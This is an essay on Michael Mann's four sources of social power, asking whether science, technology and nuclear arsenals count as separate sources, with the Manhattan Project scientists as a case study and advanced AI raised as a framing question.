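# Nuclear weapons and advanced AI as sources of social power

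## What makes something a source of social power?

In historical sociology, a source of social power is one of the basic organised means by which people achieve their goals and get others to act. The best-known list comes from the sociologist Michael Mann. *The sources of social power* (Mann, 1986), the first volume of his four-volume history of power from prehistory to the present, names ideological, economic, military and political power, which he calls the IEMP model. Nuclear weapons are not on the list, even though in the decades after 1945 they gave a handful of governments the means to destroy whole societies, which looks like as large a change in power as any in history. Advanced AI, meaning the most capable general AI models and the agents built on them, could be a new source of power or a new means of exercising the existing ones. The answer depends on what qualifies as a source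 of power.

In *An interview with Michael Mann*, Mann told Adereth that his involvement in Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament persuaded him to add military power as a fourth form of social power. The theorists he was teaching at the time had used three. Max Weber had class, status and party, and the structural Marxists had economic, ideological and political levels. Mann thought the arms race had more in common with the Great Power struggles of earlier centuries, while many of his friends on the left saw it as a product of the struggle between capitalism and communism. His view led him to separate military from political power. Nuclear weapons therefore helped persuade Mann to add a form of power that had existed long before them.

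The publisher's description of the fourth volume of Mann's *The Sources of Social Power* lists nuclear weapons as one of three great crises since 1945, along with the great recession and climate change. For Mann, a crisis is an obviously urgent event that existing institutions cannot solve. Climate change can be a crisis without giving anyone a means of making others obey, so calling nuclear weapons a crisis doesn't establish what kind of power they confer.

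### The four sources

In the third volume of *The Sources of Social Power*, Mann defined power as the capacity to get others to do things they would otherwise not do. Its sources are organisational means to that end.

Ideological power draws on people's need for ultimate meaning, for shared norms and values, and for ritual. Domhoff's *The Four Networks Theory of Power* identifies the Catholic Church as its most prominent holder in Western history. In the Middle Ages, the Church supplied common rules of conduct across many small, weak states. Economic power comes from organising the extraction, transformation, distribution and consumption of the objects of nature, and it gives rise to classes. Merchants in twelfth- and thirteenth-century Europe held economic power, and they lent rulers the money for larger armies because they wanted protection from bandits and, increasingly, wanted wars that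 would open new markets.

Military power is the social organisation of concentrated, lethal violence. In 1986 Mann used the phrase "concentrated coercion", but he later found it too weak, since an employer who threatens workers with dismissal also coerces them without using military power. The definition does not require a state, so feudal levies, guerrillas, criminal gangs and the private army of the British East India Company all count.

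Mann defines political power as the centralised regulation of a territory, so only states have it. Weber, more broadly, found political power in organisations of every sort. A state's political power can be very modest. In a passage that Domhoff quotes, Mann described a king's government around 1505 that paid for the household and a few counsellors, administered supreme justice, regulated trade across borders, issued coin and sometimes went to war, almost certainly for less than one percent of national wealth. This was still a distinct kind of power, because a single centre made rules for a whole territory. Most theorists treat the military as one aspect of the state, and critics still dispute Mann's decision to separate the two.

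*Sources of power*, a short summary of the 1986 volume, matches each source to a human need: ideology to meaning, the economy to subsistence, the military to physical defence, and the state to the usefulness of central regulation. Mann wrote in 1986 that these sources are primary because of the organisational means each possesses, not because of the strength of the desires behind them. People also strongly desire sex and company, but neither is on the list, because a need qualifies only if it has given rise to an organisation that can then do other things as well.

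### Three pairs of distinctions

Mann also sorts power by how it works, and these distinctions cut across the four sources.

Collective power, an idea from the American sociologist Talcott Parsons, is the power people gain by cooperating. In Mann's version, quoted in Schroeder's *Introduction* to *An Anatomy of Power*, people who cooperate enhance their joint power "over third parties or over nature". For example, Mann notes that between 1900 and 2010, rising productivity in farming and industry let the world's population grow about fourfold, to nearly 7 billion, while people on average became bigger and lived twice as long. Distributive power is the power some people have over others. *The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) gives the example of the Chinese emperor, who as Son of Heaven "owned" the whole of China and could do as he wished with anyone in it. Most relations involve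 both kinds of power. Workers and employers, for instance, fight over wages but also have to run the factory together.

The second distinction is between extensive and intensive power. *Interrogations Week 8*, by Slez, Chakraborty and colleagues, quotes definitions of both from 1986. Extensive power organises large numbers of people over far-flung territories for "minimally stable cooperation". Intensive power organises people tightly and gets a high level of commitment from them. Medieval Christendom was extensive because it covered most of a continent and required fairly little of most believers from day to day. The fascist paramilitaries between the world wars were intensive because they were small, street-level groups whose members would fight for one another. Economic power usually combines the two, since it links close-knit local production to long chains of exchange.

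Finally, power may be authoritative or diffused. Authoritative power works by command and conscious obedience, as in the Soviet Union, where any significant power had to pass through the command structure of the party and state. Diffused power spreads without a commander, as in the markets of nineteenth-century capitalism, which constrained everyone who bought or sold in them. People tended to experience this constraint as impersonal, even natural.

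For weapons and machines, the most important distinction is between collective power and power over others. A new technique very often raises collective power, but it may not settle who will command whom.

### Analytic tools for a "patterned mess"

Mann sees social life as a "patterned mess" of overlapping networks with different boundaries. A religion, for example, crosses frontiers that a tax system does not. He rejects the idea that the four sources are separate departments of society, with churches in one, firms in another, and armies and ministries in the other two. To a large extent, he also rejects the notion of "a society". In the preface he added to the first volume in 2012, he described IEMP as more of a model than a hard theory, meaning a way of looking at the world and an instruction to check all four sources before explaining anything.

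Real organisations mix sources of power. A modern state regulates a territory, but it also commands an army, runs schools and employs a large part of the workforce. Mann calls this the "promiscuity of organizations and functions". In the Soviet Union, political and economic power fused almost completely. Mann argues that the distinction remains useful despite such cases, which seems right, since describing the fusion requires both concepts. One kind of power can also convert into another, as when money buys an election or an army seizes a state. Domhoff compares power to energy in physics, which changes form and has no primary form.

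It is not entirely clear how real the four sources are. Mann writes that one may speak of the "logic" of capitalism, or of relations among states, provided one remembers that these are ideal types, simplified constructs that no actual case matches. Schroeder instead interprets Mann's types of power as emerging from organised life itself, not as constructs that scholars impose on reality. The difference matters for anyone who wants to add a fifth source. If the four are mainly a scholar's instruments, a fifth is justified only if it explains things they cannot, but if they are emergent features of the world, whether a fifth exists is a question of fact. Mann does not seem troubled by the ambiguity, and his historical work falls somewhere between the two views.

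### Gunpowder: source, resource, tool and effect

A source in this sense is a form of organisation. It is easily confused with a resource, which the organisation draws on, such as iron or tax revenue; a tool, which is a technique or device it uses; and an effect, which is what changes as a result. Mann does not set out these four terms together, but he comes close in his 1984 essay on the state. He lists techniques that helped states reach into everyday life: a division of labour, literacy, coinage with standard weights and measures, and faster transport and messages. None of them, he argues, belongs to the state in particular. They are part of "general social development", open to merchants and priests as well as to kings, and none *necessarily* changes the balance between a state and the rest of society.

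Gunpowder is a harder case to sort, because it plainly did change who ruled whom. In Europe, the change began before guns. Domhoff, drawing on Mann's first volume, describes a series of battles between 1302 and 1315 in which disciplined infantry with spears defeated nobles on horseback. The nobility, which had dominated the peasantry with its own armed force, now had to rely on the state for a standing army of foot soldiers. Artillery later strengthened the state further, because large guns could destroy the castles that had protected lords from their kings. An arms race began in which only states with large armies survived, and only states that could win over lords and merchants could pay for such armies.

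Europeans later used the same methods overseas, first with naval cannon and then with handguns and field artillery on land. Mann writes that European forces could defeat Asian armies many times their size. He attributes this to an intensive form of warfare, refined over centuries of fighting within Europe, that included concentrated firepower. Gunpowder alone cannot explain it, since the Chinese had gunpowder first.

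In the case of gunpowder, the iron industry and taxes were resources, the cannon was a tool, and the ruined castles, stronger monarchies and overseas empires were effects. The source was military power, with political power growing alongside it, and both had existed for thousands of years before gunpowder. Anyone who wanted to list "gunpowder power" as a separate source would have to say who held it as distinct from military or political power. Gun founders and gunners had a valuable skill, but they mostly sold it to the princes who ruled.

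Gunpowder is a tool, but it can still be important, because a tool can outlast every organisation that first used it. Mann accepts that innovations which extend collective power, such as literacy, coinage and fossil fuels, almost never disappear once people have adopted them.

With enough ingenuity, we can attribute any invention's power to the organisation that uses it, and then no technology could ever count as a source of social power. We would learn little about nuclear weapons, and even less about AI, from a classification that no evidence could change. We can avoid this by stating the criteria for a source before considering the candidates.

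### Four tests

Mann never published criteria for including a source of power on his list. The four tests below are a reconstruction from his definitions, prefaces and replies to critics, and the numbering is not his.

1. *It serves many different goals.* Mann says that the sources are means to our "varied goals, whatever these may be", and he used nearly the same words in 1986. An army can conquer land, protect trade, put down a revolt or place its general on the throne. A church can console the dying and also raise money for a war. The test asks about the range of things people can get done with the candidate, and a device with one tremendous use does poorly on it.

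2. *It has its own carrier group and network.* A carrier group is the organised body of people who wield a source, such as a priesthood, an army or a civil service. Mann (2016), in *Response to the critics*, says that each source generates its own networks of interaction. Schroeder puts the point more strongly: power always sits in some organisation and is never free-floating. This is why Mann doubts that the ideas of the French Revolution did much beyond France. The networks that might have carried them were too weak, and military defeat in 1815 hemmed them in further. The test does not demand purity. Erik Olin Wright, the Marxist sociologist, noted in his comments on the seminar papers in Benson (2002), *Interrogations #2 with EOW comments*, that the organisations which carry power embody several sources at once. A candidate needs carriers of its own, but they may carry other things too.

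3. *It develops by its own logic, and one cannot reduce it to the other sources.* Here Mann's own words are available. In the 2016 reply he writes that each source has "its own distinct logic of development", and that the relations among the four are ultimately "orthogonal", by which he means independent and irreducible one to another. In practice this is a claim about where to look for causes. To explain a new military organisation, look first at the older ones it arose to counter. To explain Luther's theology, look first at disputes inside the Catholic Church. A source may still owe its birth to the others. States arose from particular combinations of ideological, economic and military power, Mann says, and once in existence they had properties of their own, above all the capacity to "cage" social life within a territory.

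4. *It gives some people power over others.* This follows from the definition of power as getting others to do what they otherwise would not. A technique that only made everyone more productive would add to collective power and leave open who obeys whom.

The third test, independence, is the most contestable. Matt Vidal, another member of Benson's seminar, pointed to a passage in which Mann says that production, meaning, defence and judicial settlement are all necessary for each other. Vidal asked in what sense each source is independent if it needs the rest, and how this differs from the single social whole that Mann says does not exist. Wright answered that the parts depend on one another but are only loosely coupled, unlike the parts of a machine or an organism. This preserves the idea but makes it less precise, because independence becomes a matter of degree. The question for a new candidate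 is then how much of its development the existing sources explain.

The fourth test has the least support in the texts. Mann does not say that every source must be *mainly* a matter of domination. In the preface he added in 2012 to the second volume of *The sources of social power*, Mann (1993), he says that the nineteenth-century state's role lay more in power through people than in power over them. It is best to read the test as requiring only some distributive power, in whatever proportion.

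Gunpowder easily passes this last test, since it could breach castle walls. It does moderately well on the first, since people could also use it to blast rock. It fails the second because it had no carrier group that ruled in its own right. It does badly on the third because guns improved mainly through competition between armies. Mann already allows for that when he says that military power strikes suddenly and occasionally but also has "a cumulative build-up of technique". Since military power can be expected to produce better weapons as it develops, a weapon would have to do more than improve on earlier ones to count as evidence of a new source of power.

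Mann does not say how many of the tests a candidate must pass. His four existing sources pass all of them, at least as he describes them, so a candidate that fails one is unlike every source now on the list. That is a good reason to exclude it, but not proof, because the tests are drawn from those same four sources. Mann has so far declined to add science and technology, although critics have urged him to, including Schroeder in his *Introduction* to *Global Powers*.

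## Why did Mann not count science and technology as a source?

Science has a stronger claim than gunpowder to be a fifth source of power. Scientists have their own institutions, careers and standards of proof, which neither armies nor firms invented. Critics have made this case to Mann since at least 2006, when the sociologist Jack Goldstone objected that scientific knowledge was missing from Mann's account of the rise of the West. Schroeder repeated the objection ten years later in *Global Powers*. Mann explained why he rejected science as a separate source in a long paragraph of his third volume, published in 2012, using the invention of nuclear power as his example.

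### Mann's argument

Mann first asks whether science is an ideology, which would place it under one of his existing sources of power, and decides that it is not. Ideologies, as he describes them, require a leap of faith and fill the gaps in our knowledge with beliefs that nobody can test, such as the existence of a god or the viability of a socialist future. Scientists, by contrast, aspire to be unemotional, and new evidence can always refute their claims.

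Mann then concedes much to his critics. Like the philosopher and anthropologist Ernest Gellner, he holds that modern science differs from all earlier natural philosophy because it can transform the material world. It has enormously increased people's collective power, for good or ill, above all in the second industrial revolution, when new electrical, chemical and steel industries grew up around 1900. The Finnish sociologist Risto Heiskala reports in *Michael Mannin maailmanhistoria ja vallan muodot* ("Michael Mann's world history and the forms of power", 2015) that Mann also conceded he should have paid science more attention.

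Mann did not count science and technology as a source of social power because, he argues, science has "very little distributive power", meaning power over other people. Scientists know that their findings can be refuted, and so, he writes, "charlatans apart, they rarely try to command our obedience". They also work in small elite professions and research institutes that have almost no capacity to mobilise a social movement, as he says Schroeder accepts. They create great techniques of power, but usually for others to use. In the case of nuclear power, the holders of economic, political and military power took charge of what the scientists had invented. Mann still calls science an anomaly and admits that it complicates his model.

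This argument works only if a source must give some people power over others (distributive power), and Mann does not defend that premise. He set a different standard in *The sources of social power revisited* (2006), where he said that his sources are embodied in real networks of people. He said these networks have some causal autonomy because they have emergent properties, which are properties of the whole that individual members lack. In 2012 he wrote that science also has "emergent properties" in raising collective power. Science therefore comes close to qualifying by the 2006 standard, and only its lack of distributive power keeps it off the list. The distributive power test is the last of the four and has the least support in Mann's texts.

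Another difficulty is that power can be diffused, like that of markets, and need not involve commands. Mann himself says that science, like ideology, spreads diffusely, wherever people communicate. Scientists rarely give orders, which shows that they have little authoritative power, but they could still have diffused power. Mann could reply that markets favour identifiable owners who organise to protect their privileges, while a scientific theory is open to anyone who can understand it. The germ theory of disease, for instance, gave doctors some authority over their patients, but governments made quarantine and vaccination compulsory.

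Mann treats technology differently from science. He defines industrialisation partly by the development of tools and techniques, and he credits capitalism with most technological innovation. He says economic inventions are rarely sudden breakthroughs and usually result from many people tinkering. On this view, most technology already has a place in the model as a product of economic power. The bomb fits this description poorly, because no market demanded it and less than seven years passed between the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938 and the first test explosion in July 1945.

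### Schroeder's three sources

Schroeder counts the sources differently. According to Mann, Schroeder sees science as the third major autonomous structure of modern societies, alongside market capitalism and the state. In *Mann's globalizations and their limits*, Schroeder (2016) calls it technoscientific culture and argues that it is a separate source of power. He argues this because science produces knowledge that is certain, which researchers replicate and refine with standardised technologies. No previous civilisation's science made discoveries so rapidly, and he thinks science now dominates every ideology.

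Schroeder has three sources where Mann has four. He follows cultural, economic and political processes, which seems to leave military power without a place of its own. Mann was unlikely to accept that, since, as Heiskala notes, Mann's histories repeatedly show military and political control separating, for example in western Europe and Japan after the Second World War.

Schroeder is most persuasive when he argues that science is independent of other sources of power. Earlier experiments with neutrons and uranium explain the discovery of fission better than anything a general or an industrialist wanted. He is less persuasive on organisation. In the same book he praises Mann for refusing to explain social change by ideologies that have no organisation behind them, and the same standard applies to science. Universities and laboratories could provide that organisation, but most of them depend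 on money from states and firms, whereas the medieval Church collected its own tithes.

### Heiskala's artefactual power

Heiskala proposes a broader source, artefactual power, which covers science as an institution as well as tools, technologies, other man-made objects and all infrastructure. He thinks the best explanations in Mann's first volume depended on such things. An ancient army could march at most 30 kilometres a day, and for no more than three days without fresh supplies, so even an emperor who claimed absolute power could not easily send troops further than about 90 kilometres. A new plough, drawn by oxen or horses, let farmers work the deep soils of central and northern Europe, which helped move the centre of European power away from the Mediterranean. In Heiskala's view, Mann neglected these things in the later volumes, which are mostly political history.

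Heiskala blames a habit that sociologists took from Émile Durkheim, a founder of their discipline, who held that they should explain social facts only by other social facts. He prefers the approach of Bruno Latour and other actor-network theorists, who study people and things as parts of the same networks, although he complains about their literary tricks.

Heiskala also adds natural power, the advantages and limits that come from human biology and the physical environment. Early civilisations arose mostly in river valleys where people could irrigate their fields. Crops and farming methods spread more easily across Eurasia, which lies largely along the same latitudes, than through Africa or the Americas, which run from north to south. Heiskala admits that this addition is even more open to dispute than artefactual power, because nature exists without human organisation.

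Finally, Heiskala widens ideological power to cultural power. He calls the result the NACEMP model (natural, artefactual, cultural, economic, military and political power) in *The evolution of the sources of social power, and some extensions* (2016), the longer English version of the article. In *For a Holistic Social Science* (2018), he replaced "military" with "violence-related". His larger aim is to reunite the social sciences. In *Pitäisikö yhteiskuntatieteet avata?* ("Should the social sciences be opened up?"), he argues that even Mann's model is too narrow for the most urgent problems of the age.

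Heiskala answers two objections to artefactual power. Mann himself objects that technology raises collective power without giving anyone power over others. Heiskala replies that motorways and the internet greatly favour people who have cars and computers, and marginalise everyone else. Walls exclude people more brutally, as many Germans found in Berlin and many Mexicans have found at the US border.

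The Berlin Wall is a weaker counterexample to Mann than roads are, because its power over people came from the state that guarded it. On the night of 9 November 1989 the wall was as solid as it had been that morning, but it no longer kept anyone in once the East German guards opened the crossings. Roads are harder for Mann to account for. Once a region has built its shops and workplaces around the car, a person without one is at a disadvantage whoever governs, and nobody has to enforce that disadvantage. This looks like diffused power, though it is hard to name the group that wields it.

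The other objection is that every source needs a carrier group. Mann insists that ideas can do nothing unless somebody organises them. Heiskala answers that modern media carry too many messages for any priesthood or profession to control their combined effect, so culture has gained some independence from its carriers. He makes a similar argument about artefacts. People use them for ideological, economic, military and political ends, but they also have many unintended effects, especially in combination, and to that extent they have a power of their own.

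Heiskala and Mann use "power" differently. For Mann, a source is a means by which people pursue their goals, and an unintended effect is by definition not a means to anybody's goal. Car exhaust changes the climate, but no one uses it to make others obey. Heiskala has shown that artefacts are important causes, but that doesn't make them a source of power in Mann's sense. He partly concedes this when he says that the enlarged model is no longer a model of social power alone.

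He offers the enlarged model only as an additional tool, for cases where it works better than the original, and gives two examples. With contraception and infant formula, biology constrains the lives of men and women less than it did, and neither technology fits obviously into Mann's four sources. The environmental crisis, which Mann himself considers a grave threat, is hard to describe without concepts for nature and technology. These examples are reasonable grounds for adding sources if the sources are tools for scholars, but weaker grounds if a source has to be an organisation that really exists.

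Mann answered both critics in 2016 and kept his four sources. The opening of *Response to the critics* restates them and adds none for science or artefacts. According to the index of *Global Powers*, the book in which the reply appeared, he then discussed science and technology for about two pages and Heiskala's model for about two more. The index also lists the pages on science under collective power, which suggests that he stood by his 2012 argument.

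### The scientists who built the bomb

Mann's claim implies that when scientists disagree with people who hold other sources of power about how to use an invention, the scientists will lose. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, is a good test because some of its scientists put their disagreement in writing.

In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the Franck Report to the secretary of war, Henry Stimson. They warned that a surprise attack on Japan would cost the United States the trust of other countries and start an arms race, and they proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island first. Franck had joined the project on condition that he could put his views on the bomb's use to someone at the highest level. He got a limited hearing, but only after Stimson's advisory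 committee had recommended using the bomb against Japan without warning.

The committee also asked four leading physicists for their opinion, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, which was building the bomb. They replied on 16 June that they could see no acceptable alternative to direct military use, and that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised. These four had the best chance of being heard, and their attitude was almost exactly the one Mann attributes to scientists.

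Leo Szilard, the physicist who had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, organized a petition to President Truman. The final version, dated 17 July 1945, carried 70 signatures and asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the detailed terms. Oppenheimer would not let it circulate at Los Alamos. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the project, held it until 1 August, and Truman almost certainly never saw it. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

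Oppenheimer's influence lasted longer. After the war he chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons. In October 1949 the committee advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but three months later Truman ordered work on it to go ahead. In 1954, after a hearing that covered his past communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, the commission voted four to one to deny him access to secret information, with Henry Smyth, its only scientist, dissenting.

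These episodes support Mann on the main point. The scientists could advise and protest, but they had no veto over the use of what they had made, and the government could shut out even the most famous of them. They also could not stop the work by leaving. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos for reasons of conscience in late 1944, once it was clear that Germany had no bomb, and the project went on without him. Klaus Fuchs had a much larger effect on world politics, but he had it by giving the design of the plutonium bomb to another state, the Soviet Union.

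Oppenheimer's fall shows that scientists were subordinate to the government, but subordination alone cannot disqualify science as a source of power. Armies in most democracies also take orders from civilians, and nobody concludes from Truman's dismissal of General Douglas MacArthur in 1951 that military power is not a source. However, armies in many other countries have overthrown their governments, which physicists have never done. An army has its own chain of command and can turn it against the people it serves. The scientists of 1945 had no comparable organisation, and they disagreed among themselves.

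The bomb's designers may have had more power than they used. Mann takes from Marx the idea that a class becomes a real actor only when its members have some collective organisation as well as a common position. The designers shared a position, and in 1943 they would have been very hard to replace, but they never attempted a collective refusal. Their defeat therefore shows how little power they exercised, but it is weaker evidence of how much they could have had.

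In late 1945, scientists formed associations and lobbied Congress against a bill they feared would leave the army in control of atomic energy. The law Congress passed in 1946 gave control to a civilian commission instead. This counts against Mann's view that scientists can hardly mobilise anyone, although they won by persuading legislators, who held the political power.

Scientists also had a good deal of influence over what governments considered doing. Szilard drafted the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939, warning that a bomb might be possible, and Roosevelt responded by setting up a committee on uranium. Edward Teller, who campaigned for the hydrogen bomb and testified against Oppenheimer, helped to found a second weapons laboratory in 1952. Without such people, military and political leaders would not have known what to ask for. Mann's phrase about science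 serving others leaves out how much scientists can shape what they are asked to do.

The case is also a favourable one for Mann because the government paid for the bomb, owned the laboratories and materials, and kept the work secret in wartime. Inventors who own what they build, as the leaders of AI companies partly do, are in a different position. The defeat of the Chicago scientists is no evidence against Heiskala, who attributes power to artefacts and their combined effects, not to the people who design them.

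Scientists regained much of their standing as advisers after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957. President Eisenhower brought a science advisory committee into the White House, and its members helped make the technical case for limiting nuclear tests. President Nixon abolished the committee in 1973, after some members had publicly opposed his plans for missile defence and a supersonic airliner.

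## Where do historical sociologists place nuclear arsenals, and why?

Mann has never assigned nuclear weapons to one of his four sources in print. For almost forty years he has written about them mainly in connection with war and rivalry between states, which suggests that he counts them as military power. At times, though, he treats them as a question of who governs, which points to political power. Anthony Giddens and Martin Shaw, two other British sociologists who wrote about war in the last years of the Cold War, used their own schemes and did not address the question in Mann's terms.

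### Mann's writings on the bomb

Mann's first long discussion appeared in New Left Review in 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union together had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads. It was about militarism, which he defined as regarding war and the preparation for war as normal and desirable. He meant the definition to cover more than openly warlike figures such as John Wayne. Modern societies bring up their children fairly peacefully, so their militarism is harder to see than that of ancient Persia or early modern Prussia, but he thought it could still threaten human survival.

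The essay divides modern warfare at its highest level into limited, citizen and nuclear phases. Most European wars between about 1648 and 1914 were limited. When Prussia fought Austria in 1866, leaders on both sides expected a short war that would do little damage, and the Austrians negotiated after their first defeats. In citizen war, governments mobilised whole populations, as in the two world wars. Mann argued that habits from these earlier phases had survived into the nuclear one. Elites in East and West shared what he called "deterrence-science militarism", which kept the old staff colleges' belief that experts could plan a war rationally. The Soviet people had a militarised socialism, while Western citizens followed wars rather as they followed sport. Mann considered the West's combination of expert planners and excitable spectators especially unstable.

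On Mann's account, the bomb opened a new phase of military power rather than creating a separate kind of power. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz had taught that success in war comes from mobilising a state's resources and concentrating them against the enemy's armies. According to Mann, this principle weakened during the Second World War, when commanders also began to target global communications routes and civilian populations. Nuclear strategy then added further "shifts of emphasis", but he still saw "an unbroken history" of military science from Clausewitz to the Pentagon's war-gamers. Schroeder expected in 2006 that the nuclear age, once Mann wrote its history, would partly vindicate his decision to treat military power separately.

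*The sources of social power, Vol. 4* (Mann, 2012) gives surprisingly little space to nuclear weapons. It has a chapter each on the great recession and climate change, but none on the bomb, the other great crisis of the period. Mann treats the avoidance of mutual destruction as a rare success of coordination between states. The two superpowers set up a direct line between their capitals in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and from 1972 they limited some of their weapons by treaty. Their task was easier than the one governments now face with climate change, because only two states had to agree and both knew how quickly failure would kill their people.

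In the volume's *Conclusion*, Mann (2013) writes that the easing of the Cold War and the advent of nuclear weapons brought "a decline in usable military power" and far fewer wars between states. The superpowers had more destructive force than any earlier state but could do less with it, because using it against each other would have been suicidal.

In *Wars, Rulers, Rationality* (Mann, 2023), a later work on the causes of war, Mann argues that small groups of rulers and advisers have nearly always made the decision to fight, in democracies as well as dictatorships. His extreme example is the American president's power to release missiles that could destroy the world, which he says Putin and Xi also have. He places this example under the heading "Political Power", not in a discussion of armies. He repeats it in *Explaining the Irrationality of War*, where he adds that a war between today's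 rival imperial centres could end all human civilisation. In *Empires at War*, a review of Mann, the historian Adam Tooze similarly describes mutually assured destruction as a condition in which "ill-matched pairs of men" held the future of life in their hands.

In the 2023 article, Mann also writes that rulers often learn from a bad war not to start another, as several did in Latin America after independence. He warns that in an age of nuclear weapons and climate change, such lessons may come too late for humans to survive. During the Cold War, the superpowers avoided fighting each other directly by shifting their conflict onto client states and movements, which was rational for them but usually not for their clients.

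Even so, Mann explains one change in warfare since 1945 without mentioning nuclear weapons. Conquerors used to eliminate states, and over 70 Chinese polities were reduced to one. Today a defeated country nearly always survives, even when its ruler is killed. Mann attributes this to international and nationalist norms. If he thought the bomb had created a new source of power, he would probably have given it a larger role in his explanation.

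### Giddens and Shaw

In *The Nation-State and Violence* (1985), Giddens identified four basic institutions of modernity: capitalism, industrialism, surveillance and the state's control of the means of violence. He argued that none of the four can be reduced to the others, although they developed together in Europe. He also complained that Marx and the other founders of sociology had left their successors badly prepared to think about war.

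Giddens traced modern weapons to the industrialisation of war. In the nineteenth century, railways moved armies, the telegraph carried their orders and factories made their guns. Nuclear missiles continue that development. Unlike Mann, Giddens has a separate category, industrialism, for the use of machines to transform nature, but he places nuclear missiles with the means of violence, presumably because of what they do and who controls them.

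He also matched each institution with a social movement that contests it: the labour movement with capitalism, movements for free speech and democracy with surveillance, ecological movements with industrialism, and peace movements with the means of violence. In this scheme, protests against cruise missiles in the 1980s and protests against nuclear power stations were aimed at different institutions, though many people joined both. Giddens did not ask whether nuclear arsenals should count as a separate institution.

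Shaw gave war a larger role than Giddens did. In *Dialectics of War* (1988), he described nuclear war as the logical end of total war, in which a state mobilises its whole society and so makes it a target. Bombers in the Second World War attacked factories and the workers' houses around them. A nuclear exchange would destroy both within hours, before anyone could mobilise. In *Post-Military Society* (1991), Shaw concluded that military power had become more destructive but less connected to ordinary life. In 1957, for example, the British government announced the end of conscription in the same white paper that made nuclear deterrence the centre of its defence policy.

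Shaw treats warfare as a distinct kind of social activity, and nuclear weapons as its most extreme form. Like Giddens, he has no list of sources of power to which he could have added the bomb. The three sociologists therefore agree fairly closely on where the bomb belongs. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they knew one another's work and were writing in the same country during the same dispute over American missiles, when it was natural to think of the bomb as a problem of war.

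### The arsenal and the four tests

None of the three defends the placement at length, but we can reconstruct the reasons by applying the four tests from Mann's definitions to a nuclear arsenal. I use "arsenal" to mean the warheads, the missiles and aircraft that carry them, and the people who operate them.

An arsenal serves a very narrow range of goals. Both superpowers looked for peaceful uses for nuclear explosions. The United States carried out 27 tests for this purpose between 1961 and 1973, and found that gas released by underground explosions was too radioactive to sell. The Soviet Union set off more than a hundred explosions before it gave up in 1988, creating an artificial lake in Kazakhstan and sealing several runaway gas wells. Reactors and medical isotopes are far more useful, but neither requires an arsenal. Weapons can also bring prestige. Ernest Bevin, the British foreign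 secretary, wanted a bomb with a Union Jack on it in 1946, after the Americans had treated him with less respect than he thought Britain deserved. Apart from that, an arsenal can destroy things or threaten to, and governments have had mixed results using such threats to win concessions.

An ordinary army can govern much better than a nuclear arsenal can, because it can occupy a country and run it for a while. Mann distinguishes the tight hierarchy and comradeship inside an armed force from the much looser power it has over people within its striking range. Ancient armies could already raid land they could not rule. Intercontinental missiles extend the striking range to the whole planet, but their crews cannot tax or govern the people within that range.

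The arsenal also has no carrier group outside the existing sources of power. Armed forces look after the weapons, and heads of government claim the right to order their use. The best candidate for a separate group is the US Strategic Air Command, which operated the country's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. It had its own doctrine and strong opinions about targets, and from 1960 its commander directed the staff that drew up the national nuclear war plan. The Soviet Union made its strategic missile forces a separate service in 1959. Both organisations had considerable influence, but they were still part of the military, with ranks, uniforms and government funding.

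Whether nuclear arsenals are independent of Mann's existing sources of power is harder to decide. Military rivalry explains much of the order in which states acquired the bomb. Stalin greatly expanded the Soviet programme after Hiroshima and tested a weapon in 1949. China followed in 1964, after American threats and a break with Moscow; India tested a device in 1974, ten years after China; and Pakistan responded to India's 1998 tests with its own within weeks. South Africa secretly built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, as the war in Angola wound down and apartheid was ending. Prestige and domestic politics mattered too, particularly in Britain and France, but these also belong to Mann's existing sources.

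The historian E. P. Thompson, a leading campaigner for nuclear disarmament, thought this sort of explanation was too rational. In *Notes on Exterminism* (1980) he argued that weapons systems had acquired a momentum of their own, which neither side's interests could explain any longer. Laboratories, the armed services and strategists kept pressing for the next weapon. If Thompson was right, nuclear arsenals might pass the test of independent development.

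The sociologist Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance, gives a more detailed account. He found that missiles became more accurate because organisations pushed for it, not through natural technical progress. The US Air Force pushed hard because it wanted to hit Soviet missile silos. The navy at first cared less, since its submarines could deter an attack by threatening cities. MacKenzie's evidence supports Thompson's view that organisations at home drove the arms race as much as the enemy did. But those organisations were mostly armed services and the laboratories that worked for them, so the momentum was military.

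The arsenal easily passes the test of power over others. A government that fears nuclear retaliation may give up an attack it would otherwise have made, and in Mann's sense this is power over that government even if no missile is ever launched. Across the tests, the bomb does about as well as gunpowder, except on range, where it does worse. These results are a good reason to call the bomb a means of military power, but they don't settle whether its power is *only* military.

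### Is the bomb military or political power?

Mann describes political power as institutionalised and confined to a territory, and military power as often arbitrary and able to expand beyond any border. He calls political power in some ways "the very opposite" of military power.

A nuclear arsenal has features of both military and political power. Its use would cause more lethal and concentrated violence than any other weapon could, almost entirely against people outside the state's territory. Yet no government has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, and the daily work of keeping them consists of inspections, checklists and rules about who may give an order. Few weapons have had so much political regulation built into them. In 1962, for example, President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe so that the soldiers who held them could not set them off without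 permission from above.

Mann divides relations between states into "hard" and "soft" geopolitics. Hard geopolitics, which covers war, threatening diplomacy and military alliances, is mainly an extension of military power. Soft geopolitics, the peaceful negotiation of economic, legal and other agreements, extends political power. Deterrence is clearly hard geopolitics, but arms control is less easy to classify because it consists of peaceful negotiation about the means of making threats.

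The Italian sociologist Gianfranco Poggi rejected the division between military and political power. In *Forms of Power* (2001) he recognised only economic, ideological and political power, and he made control over violence the basis of political power. This makes an army a specialised part of the political apparatus. He defended this position in a 2006 chapter, *Political power un-manned: a defence of the Holy Trinity from Mann's military attack*. If Poggi is right, the bomb belongs entirely to political power, as its most violent form.

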